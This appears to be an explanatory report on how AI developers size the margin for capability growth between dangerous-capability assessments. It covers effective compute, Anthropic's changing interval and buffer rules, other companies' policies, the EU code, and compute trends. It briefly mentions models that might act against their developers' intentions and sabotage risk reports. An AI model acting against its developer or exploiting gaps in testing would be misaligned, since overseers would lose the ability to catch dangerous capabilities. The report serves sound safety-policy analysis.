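# Estimating how far AI capability can rise between two dangerous-capability assessments

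## What a capability-growth allowance is

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with little human help. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published policies that tie such tests to safeguards, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The core of such a policy is a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, the company will guard it more strictly against theft and misuse.

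Dangerous-capability tests can be slow. Some are multiple-choice exams, but others have people attempt a difficult task with and without the model's help. Anthropic (2023) warned in the first version of its policy that serious evaluations may take a long time because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first (train it further on narrow material). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that developers cannot run these tests constantly. They therefore test at intervals and continue developing their models in between.

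A capability-growth allowance is the margin a developer leaves for gains in AI capability between two dangerous-capability assessments. Suppose a developer tests a model today, finds it below the level that calls for stronger safeguards, and plans the next full test for six months from now. By then the developer will probably have trained a more capable model. If that model crosses the level in month four, the developer will have a dangerous model with weaker safeguards than it promised, and may not find out for another two months. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) count this among the ways a testing schedule can fail in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

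### The terms and the pass rule

The *capability threshold* is the level of capability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. *Headroom* is the distance from a model's measured capability up to that threshold. The *assessment interval* is the gap between two full dangerous-capability assessments, which a developer can measure in months or in growth of effective compute (explained below). The *capability-growth allowance* is the room left below the threshold for gains the developer expects before the next assessment. It is one part of the *buffer*, which is the whole distance between the level that triggers action and the threshold.

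Published policies rarely separate the allowance from the buffer. They use the term "safety buffer" or "safety margin" for both, and give either one combined number or none. The idea of an allowance still appears, for example in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment.

The rule for passing a model is short:

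measured score + allowance < threshold

Take an invented scale on which a model scores 60 and the threshold is 75, so that the headroom is 15 points. The developer's models have been gaining 20 points a year and the next assessment is six months off. The allowance is then 20 × 0.5 = 10 points, the projected score is 70, and the model passes with 5 points to spare. Changing either the interval or the growth rate can reverse the verdict:

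| Growth (points a year) | Interval | Allowance | Score + allowance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 months | 10 | 70 | pass |
| 20 | 12 months | 20 | 80 | fail |
| 40 | 6 months | 20 | 80 | fail |
| 40 | 3 months | 10 | 70 | pass |

Every row describes the same model, which scores 60. At 20 points a year, growth uses up the 15 points of headroom in nine months, so any interval of nine months or longer fails. If growth doubles, the developer can get the same verdict as before by testing twice as often.

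A developer can also apply the rule by subtracting the allowance from the threshold to get an alert level, which is 65 in the first row. The developer then acts on any model that scores 65 or more, even though 65 is 10 points below the danger level. It can do so without shelving the model, by putting the stronger safeguards in place early, testing again sooner, or examining whether the test was too cautious. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for that last response, but only after a pause in training. An allowance that is too large therefore has a drawback too, because it leads to safeguards and delays before they are needed.

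Real thresholds are harder to define than a 75 on a scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon enough to "meaningfully" raise the harm they could do, and notes that defining "meaningfully" takes a lot of work. Testers can't run the real event, so they use proxy tasks, such as questions about how to synthesise a pathogen. The pass rule only works if the score, the threshold and the growth rate are all on the same scale. Most published growth data covers general ability, not pathogen tasks, and relating the two is a large part of the difficulty.

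A developer that tests every new model before release still needs an allowance, because a model can pose risks before its release and change after it. Google commits to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. But thieves can steal an unreleased model, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that training a model or using it internally is already risky if the model might act against its developer's intentions. After release, Google decides case by case whether later versions have changed enough to need a full assessment. Periodic reviews narrow these gaps but don't close them. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its publicly deployed models and the internal ones that it thinks pose significant extra risk.

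### New models and improvements to an old one

The allowance covers capability gains from models that the developer trains before the next assessment, whether a successor model or a later checkpoint (a saved state of a model further along in training). It excludes gains from giving the already assessed model better prompts, better tools or fine-tuning.

The gains from improving an old model can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of the cases. Other researchers then gave the same model a better *scaffold*, software that organises its steps and lets it use tools. Without any retraining, it succeeded on 71% of the cases at the first attempt and on all of them with repeated attempts.

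Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure such gains in a common unit. They estimate how much more training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. If it would have needed five times as much, the "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The individual figures are rough, because they come from other people's published results and many of the gains hold only in a narrow domain. The low cost matters more here, because it lets many people outside the few companies that can train a frontier model write a better scaffold for one.

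There is good reason to keep gains from new models separate from later gains in what users do with existing ones, because a trend fitted to newly released models measures only how much better each model is than the one before. Anthropic's 2023 policy accordingly required an assessment after a set growth in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind adopted the same split in the first version of its framework.

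The two kinds of growth overlap. Extensive fine-tuning by the developer can in effect produce a successor, and developers presumably test each new model with the newest tools, so the trend already includes some of the gain from tools. A developer that adds a full allowance for each will count part of the growth twice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, handles the problem by requiring a developer to update its risk report whenever further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use materially change what a model can do.

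A buffer must also cover capability that the model already has but the test failed to bring out, because a test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Effective compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, but capability also rises as developers learn to get more out of each operation.

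*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It rises as methods and training data improve. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that gpt-oss-20b, a small recent model from OpenAI, does much better than the older GPT-3 on a broad knowledge exam, though both took the same amount of training compute.

*Effective compute* combines the two:

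effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

If a developer trains its next model with three times the compute, using methods that need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown 3 × 2 = 6 times. Researchers have used the idea since at least 2020, when *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* charted effective compute in terms of these two components. Effective compute suits an allowance because a developer could double it by improving its methods, without buying new chips, and a rule that counted only operations would miss that growth.

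The product is an approximation and can go wrong in a few ways. One is that effective compute depends on how performance is measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that an evaluator has to choose a performance measure first, then estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to get the same result. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested using the model's error in predicting held-out text. Another measure, such as exam scores, could give a different figure for the same pair of models.

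The gain may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes it as a function f(C): if the old methods need compute C to reach some level of performance, the new methods need C/f(C). The simple product is exact if f is constant. If f grows with C, a developer that measures its efficiency gain in small experiments will underestimate the gain in its largest training run, and its allowance will be too small. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a hypothetical example of an innovation that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and a factor of ten for an enormous one.

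But *GATE* also raises the possibility that new methods do more to reduce the compute needed for capabilities models already have than to extend what the best models can do. Because an allowance concerns the best models, one based on effective compute will be larger than necessary if much of the measured efficiency gain comes from making existing capabilities take less compute.

### Two routes to an estimate

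A developer can get from past data to an expected gain by forecasting the inputs or by extending the trend in scores.

Forecasting the inputs means estimating how fast training compute and algorithmic efficiency will grow over the interval, multiplying the two to get the growth in effective compute, and converting that growth into points of capability. Suppose that every tenfold rise in effective compute adds 20 points on the invented scale, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year (fourfold from training compute and 2.5-fold from efficiency). In six months it would grow by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times, which adds 10 points.

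To extend the trend, the developer ignores compute and plots the scores of successive leading models against their release dates, then fits a line. A slope of 20 points a year implies a rise of 10 points in six months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) provide a basis for both in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, extrapolated the trend among record-setting models, and separately estimated how capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. They acknowledge that the extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend. When they reconstructed a forecast using only data up to September 2024, it was slightly too low for the following year, probably because developers had just begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

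Neither route is clearly better. The trend in scores needs fewer assumptions, and outsiders can check it. But a developer usually knows something that the trend does not reflect, such as that its next training run will use far more compute than the last, and only the input forecast can use that knowledge. The input forecast's weakness is that it has to convert compute into points, and even a small error in the points gained per tenfold increase in compute directly affects the allowance. If the two routes give very different answers, the gap is a reason to doubt the smaller one.

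### What the developer has to choose

Whichever route it takes, a developer must choose a growth rate, an interval and a tolerated exceedance probability, which is the chance it will accept that actual growth exceeds the allowance. The toy example so far leaves out this probability. It uses average growth as the allowance, which is too small about half the time.

Suppose that gains over six months average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and follow a bell curve. A developer that accepts a 1 in 10 chance of being caught out needs an allowance of 13.8 points. The projected score is 73.8, and the model still passes. A developer that accepts only 1 in 100 needs 17 points, which takes the projection to 77, and the same model fails. (With real data the spread has to come from a prediction interval, which is wider than the uncertainty of the fitted line.)

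The growth rate is estimated from evidence, and the interval depends partly on cost, but the exceedance probability is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which benchmark data can't settle. Companies have been reluctant to state such judgements. All twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A developer that hasn't defined its risk tolerance could defend an allowance of 10 points or 17 from the same data.

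## Assessment intervals and buffers in developers' policies and the EU Code

In September 2023 Anthropic specified numerical values for both the interval between its tests and the buffer below its thresholds. It withdrew the buffer figure a year later. The EU's code of practice now calls for a safety margin but lets developers decide its size.

### Anthropic's 4x interval and 6x buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the safeguards in place. This is hard because developers train models in discrete sizes, so the next one may be several times larger than the last, and because testing a half-trained model takes effort. Anthropic therefore decided to test for the next level's capabilities after every 4x increase in effective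 compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. It aimed for a 6x buffer, designing the tests so that a model would trigger them at about one-sixth of the effective compute it would need to reach the real threshold.

The buffer has to be larger than the interval because a model can pass a test by a hair. Suppose that models reach the threshold at 100 units of effective compute. With a 6x buffer, the tests trigger at 100 ÷ 6, or about 17 units. A model just under 17 units passes, and the developer can then scale up fourfold, to about 67 units, before it has to test again. The larger model triggers the tests, but it is still below 100. Training can continue for another factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 while the testers work, which is the reason Anthropic gave for making the buffer larger than the interval. The same sum for other buffers, with tests still every 4x, shows where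 the scheme breaks down:

| Buffer | Tests trigger at | Next test, at worst | Room to train during tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 33 units | 133 units | none, already past the threshold |
| 4x | 25 units | 100 units | none |
| 6x | 17 units | 67 units | 1.5x |
| 8x | 12.5 units | 50 units | 2x |

How long the 1.5x increase in compute takes depends on the training run. If the chips work at a steady pace, a run that took two months to reach 67 units will reach 100 units after another month, which is how long the testers have.

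If effective compute grew smoothly, the three-month rule would have required an assessment before the 4x rule did. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute would rise only about 1.8 times in three months, and a 4x rise in that time would take 256-fold growth a year. The 4x rule mattered for sudden jumps, such as a training run much larger than the one before.

If a model triggered a test and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the model had already passed the real threshold, staff would lock down access to it and senior executives would consider deleting it. The 6x target for the buffer was also a ceiling. If Anthropic found that a test created a buffer greater than 6x, it would consider the test too cautious, write new ones and carry on.

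### Whether 6x was enough

Anthropic's protocol explains why the buffer should exceed the interval, but it doesn't derive either number. A 5x interval with a 7.5x buffer would leave the same 1.5x for testing. One reader asked at the time why Anthropic chose 4x, and worried that a lot could go undetected between tests once models became very large. For example, a model with three times GPT-4's training compute could be in training without anyone having tested it. Anthropic seems to have shared some of this concern, since it suggested that higher safety levels might call for tests at every 2x or a larger buffer.

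A bigger problem is that Anthropic relied on the same 6x buffer for several purposes. In the worst case, growth between tests uses up 4x and growth during the tests uses up the remaining 1.5x, which leaves nothing for error in the tests. Yet Anthropic also relied on the buffer when it tested partly trained models, which can score too low because their fine-tuning is incomplete. It relied on the buffer as well for released models that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, and expected that, "given the safety buffer", it would rarely have to withdraw one.

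Those errors could be large. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, so a single new technique of that kind could use up nearly the whole 6x buffer. Anthropic did plan to test models with close to the best techniques it had, and it counted a model as dangerous if extra training costing under 1% of the original would make it so. The test score would then already include much of the gain from known techniques, but the buffer would still have to cover any techniques that nobody had yet invented.

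The buffer was also hard to put into practice. To build a test that triggers at one-sixth of the dangerous amount of compute, a developer must know how a model trained with that much compute would score, and how the score relates to the real danger. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with the techniques it had, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

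That reasoning depends on capabilities continuing to rise smoothly, and a rough estimate of the buffer is least useful if they jump instead. Two years later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

The second version of the policy, in October 2024, kept the 4x interval, lengthened the three-month interval to six months, and dropped the 6x buffer. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it concluded that the three-month schedule was leading its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it dropped the buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict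 the precise buffer it should require. Instead, Anthropic would informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect a model's results on the same tasks. It would also have to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold.

Both changes reduced the protection that the written rules gave. At the same hypothetical growth rate of tenfold a year, effective compute grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, compared with 1.8 in three. The policy therefore allowed more growth between tests while no longer specifying how large a buffer to leave for it. Anthropic's reason for the longer interval is still fair, because a rushed test is more likely to miss a capability the model already has.

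*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes Anthropic's later wording. By 2025 Anthropic was using a preliminary check to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment. A model needed one if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant that it had at least 4x the effective compute, or that six months of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out its abilities had accumulated. Anthropic measured the gains from these methods in elapsed time because it had no better metric. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing unless the executive responsible for the policy asked for it.

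One critic of the 2024 revision complained that the trigger for stronger safeguards now depended on executives' judgement rather than a test result. The same critic later conceded that the first version had not required Anthropic to fix all its tests in advance either. A narrower objection, that the revision dropped the 6x figure for the buffer, is harder to answer. With an interval of 4x, the buffer still had to be larger than 4x to prevent an overshoot, and outsiders could no longer check whether Anthropic was aiming for that.

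Version 3, introduced in February 2026, also removed the 4x trigger. Anthropic now relies on its Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of any newly released model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only internally, it must publish one within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not quantify "significantly" and contains no numerical buffer.

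These deadlines apply to publishing and do not set how often Anthropic must test. It still tests models when it releases them and reports the results in system cards. But a Risk Report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can come six months later. By then the information in the older report could be seven months old, with only the off-cycle analyses to update it.

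The purpose of the buffer had also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so Anthropic needed to know when a model was approaching that level of capability. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic would delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, though it remains free to pause at other times. An overshoot is therefore less likely to break a commitment under this policy, though it is still dangerous.

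### Acting on expected capability

Anthropic has other ways to act before a model clearly crosses a threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Such a report meets part of the next level's requirements early, so the developer depends less on measuring exactly how much headroom remains.

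The current threshold for automated research also takes forecasts into account. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that the automation of research will double the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the filing does not identify those models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Such a forecast serves the same purpose as a growth allowance, since it triggers action before the capability arrives, but outsiders have no figure to check.

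The same episode shows how late a developer can notice a change in its own growth rate. METR's external evaluation, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the company declared that they had. The case was close. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. But Anthropic also acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A developer that notices an acceleration late will base its allowance on an outdated growth rate, and the allowance will be too small.

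Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Zinner still cited it as current in mid-November. The policy may change again. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

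### Other developers' intervals

Nine of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included some rule on when to test. The table gives the main rules as they stood in December 2025, together with Anthropic's successive rules and the EU code. "No figure" means that the rule leaves the length of the interval or the size of the margin to judgement.

| Policy | What triggers an assessment | Interval and buffer | Stated reason |
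|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | growth in effective compute, or time | 4x or 3 months; 6x buffer | training can continue safely during tests |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | growth in effective compute, or accumulated improvements | 4x or 6 months; no figure for the buffer | a 3-month schedule favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| Anthropic, 2026 | time, or a "significantly more capable" model | reports every 3–6 months; no figure for the buffer | thorough reports that stay applicable for several months |
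| Google DeepMind | first external release, then any "material increase in performance" | no figure | a material change may undermine the earlier finding of acceptable risk |
| OpenAI | external release of a frontier model, a major internal agent, or an unexpected jump in capability | no figure | to cover any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold |
| Microsoft | stages of training and release, or time | at least every 6 months | to track gains from fine-tuning and tools |
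| Naver | time, or growth in performance | 3 months or 6x | performance usually rises with a system's size |
| Amazon | training, release, and major updates | no figure | updates could meaningfully enhance capabilities |
| EU code | release, a material change, or time | 6 months for the most capable models; a margin with no figure | to keep the case for acceptable risk up to date |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, is the only other developer in the table with a growth multiple. It aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, and uses the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. Under smooth growth the sixfold rule would almost never apply, because a sixfold rise every quarter is about 1,300-fold a year, but it would matter if Naver suddenly trained a much larger system. Even then, a 6x buffer like Anthropic's would be too small, because a model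 that had narrowly passed one test could reach the threshold just as the next one fell due.

Microsoft's six-month interval applies to a quick check, which the company calls a leading indicator assessment. Microsoft also runs this check during initial training, at the end of it and before release, and gives a model a deeper assessment only if the check finds frontier capabilities. This makes frequent testing less work, but the quick check needs its own buffer, because a capable model that it misses won't get the deeper assessment.

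Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Amazon tie their full assessments mainly to releases and to significant changes in a model. A release-based rule has no fixed interval, so the growth in capability between two assessments depends on how long the developer waits between releases and how far it scales up in that time. Such a rule protects users but does less about models that a company trains or uses internally. OpenAI covers part of this gap by including powerful agents that only its staff use. It also assesses a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. Google has since added the alert thresholds in its 2026 framework.

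Some developers that had not yet trained frontier models put off intensive testing until their models came closer to the frontier. Magic, a company that builds coding models, set the trigger for this testing at 50% accuracy on a public coding benchmark. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that a model is safe if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below the threshold. G42's rule saves a lot of work, but it works only if the model with lower benchmark scores also has weaker dangerous capabilities.

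California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. The provision sets a reporting interval, as Anthropic's 2026 policy does, but does not specify a margin.

Microsoft, Anthropic and the EU Code all use a six-month interval in some form, but none of them derives it from a measured growth rate. A calendar interval is easy to plan around and verify, but the growth it permits changes with the pace of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises about 3.2 times in six months, which would fit within Anthropic's old 6x buffer. At a hundredfold a year, it rises ten times in six months, which would exceed the buffer. An interval set in effective compute adjusts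 automatically to the pace of progress, though faster growth then leaves testers less time to finish.

### The EU code's safety margin

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's code of practice includes something very close to a capability-growth allowance. Under Measure 4.1, a developer must set measurable risk tiers for its models, defined mainly by capability, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

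The same measure requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk and to take account of possible changes in the risk's sources, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The margin must also allow for weaknesses in the developer's tests, such as failing to bring out everything a model can do, and for safeguards that people might get around. A developer that sized the margin only from the growth trend would therefore leave out part of what it must cover, much as Anthropic's 6x left no separate room for errors in testing.

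Under Measures 1.1 and 1.2 of the EU Code, a developer runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or several other criteria. It must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again when it has to update its report on the model.

When a deliberate change to a model prompts one of those updates, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to finish the update before releasing the change. The developer must also provide an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Because the developer reassesses deliberate changes before releasing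 them, most of the growth the margin must cover will come from models still in development and from improvements that outsiders make.

None of these measures contains a method for sizing the margin. They give no formula, unit or minimum, and they set no acceptable chance of growth exceeding the margin. The developer must describe its margin in detail in the report it gives to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can at least question the figure, which readers of most company policies cannot do.

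The code does require much of the information a method would need. Measure 3.1 lists forecasts of computing use and algorithmic efficiency among the evidence a developer might gather. Measure 1.1 requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The report on each model must also outline its planned development over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ.

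A developer could use its timeline estimate to test whether its margin is large enough. Suppose it estimates a 15% chance that it will have a model in the next tier within six months, but accepts only a 10% chance of this happening before the next assessment. Its margin is then too small for a six-month interval. It could assess again after four months, if the estimated chance by then is below 10%, or apply the next tier's safeguards now. The code leaves the developer to decide whether to use the estimate this way and what chance to accept.

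## Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Researchers know much more about growth in training compute than about growth in algorithmic efficiency, the other input to effective compute. Epoch AI's estimate of training compute growth has stayed close to fivefold a year since 2024. Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, and this spread accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in a compute-based allowance.

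### How fast training compute has grown

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026, updated 5 November). At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months.

Epoch bases this figure on models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives a constant yearly growth factor. Epoch calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the same models and refitting the line to each.

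Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covered releases up to May 2024, found that the growth rate of frontier training compute was fairly stable whether the analysis used only the largest model at each date or the largest twenty. The rate was more sensitive to unusual models. Including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowered the estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

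The 2024 analysis also checked whether a constant growth rate could reproduce the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 operations. Growth of 4x a year from there gives 1 × 10^25 for the largest model of March 2023, and 5x gives 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, used about 2 × 10^25. This wasn't a real forecast, because the data behind the growth rates included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3's release, Epoch got rates between about 3x and 7x a year, so a forecaster in 2020 would have been much less certain.

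A growth rate based on only the last year or two is imprecise because short periods contain few models, though a developer might prefer one in case growth has changed. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch found that training compute grew 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x, which is too wide to be much use.

Training compute may grow more slowly in future, because developers have scaled it up partly by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4x a year, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If they then stop getting longer and nothing else makes up for it, growth in training compute will fall from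 5x a year to about 3.6x (5 ÷ 1.4).

The supply of chips may also become a limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading companies have grown faster than the world total, which they can't keep doing once they hold most of it. Chip supply doesn't seem to be slowing them yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, and a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. Some of that spending goes on serving customers, so it is only a rough guide to training. For a six-month interval, 5x a year is still a reasonable starting point. If growth slows, the allowance will be too large rather than too small.

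### Growth comes in steps

Training compute grows in large steps because developers carry out one big pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, then build on the result for months before starting another. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last. At a growth rate of 5x a year, a 100x step equals almost three years of growth.

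The trend averages over many companies, each of whose training compute stays flat for a while and then jumps, at different times. Growth of 5x a year is equivalent to about 2.2x in six months, but in any given six months a single developer is likely to have either no new pre-training run or a full jump in compute.

Fortunately the developer knows which of these is coming, because it has to book the chips well in advance. For its own models, compute growth is partly a schedule and only partly a forecast. It can replace the trend with the actual ratio between two runs:

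growth in effective compute = (compute of next run ÷ compute of tested model) × efficiency gain between their methods

Suppose the next training run uses eight times as much compute as the tested model and finishes five months after the test. Suppose also that methods improve 3x a year and that the developer fixed the two training recipes a year apart. Effective compute then grows 8 × 3 = 24 times, whereas a smooth trend of 5x a year for compute and 3x a year for efficiency would give only 3.1x over five months. The time between recipes can easily exceed the time between tests, because a model that takes months to train already uses old methods by the time anyone assesses it.

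A schedule can still turn out wrong. Epoch thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips during a run, and the model would then use more compute than planned. Developers also have to decide what compute to count, which has become harder since 2024.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Capability can rise even when pre-training stays flat. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, which is everything a developer does to improve a model after pre-training. An allowance for capability growth based on training compute alone would have left no room for the gains in GPT-5.

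Much of the new post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended leaving post-training compute out of the count, because post-training then usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But the EU's AI Act suggests including it, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The choice made little difference in 2024, but it matters if reinforcement learning takes a large share of the total.

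Even when total training compute includes reinforcement learning, the same growth in the total can correspond to very different capability gains, depending on which stage the added compute went into. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 100, total compute only about doubles, from 101 to 200, even if the model becomes far more capable. Another tenfold rise in reinforcement learning increases the total 5.5x, from 200 to 1,100, but might well add less capability than the first increase did.

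Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, found evidence of such diminishing returns in benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models. A developer typically needs 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as from 100 times more inference compute (the compute a model uses while answering). Ord argues that increases of this size were possible only because reinforcement learning used very little compute at first, and that they will soon be impractical.

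The training total excludes inference compute, but giving an existing model more of it often raises the model's score. Users will be able to afford more inference compute over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6x. The growth allowance covers new models, so gains from running an already assessed model with more inference compute belong in the rest of the buffer. If a developer tests two successive models with different amounts of inference compute, the change in score will combine both kinds of gain, so the developer should keep the amount fixed or report scores at several levels.

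Outsiders also have to guess how efficiently a developer used its chips, while the developer can check its own records. Epoch AI assumes that pre-training runs achieve 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%. The highest assumption for reinforcement learning gives four times as much compute as the lowest, compared with just over twice as much for pre-training. Public estimates of compute will therefore get less precise as more training moves to reinforcement learning.

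### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same performance. If a 2023 model needed a third of the compute that a 2022 model needed for the same result, efficiency tripled in a year.

Two models rarely match exactly, so researchers usually have to estimate the difference. To compare GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, for example, Epoch AI looked at how exam scores rose with compute among other GPT models and estimated how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. The result is an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year, though a different pair of models or a different exam could give a different figure.

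Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used many more models. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each one's size, amount of training data and error in predicting text from standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. They then adapted a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and data:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

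L is the prediction error, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the "effective" number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and the effective amount of data. Each is the real quantity multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

If a newer model has a lower error than its size N and training data D suggest, the fit attributes the difference to better methods, through the growth rates g_N and g_D. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods alone raise effective compute at the rate g_N + g_D, doubling it every ln 2 ÷ (g_N + g_D) years.

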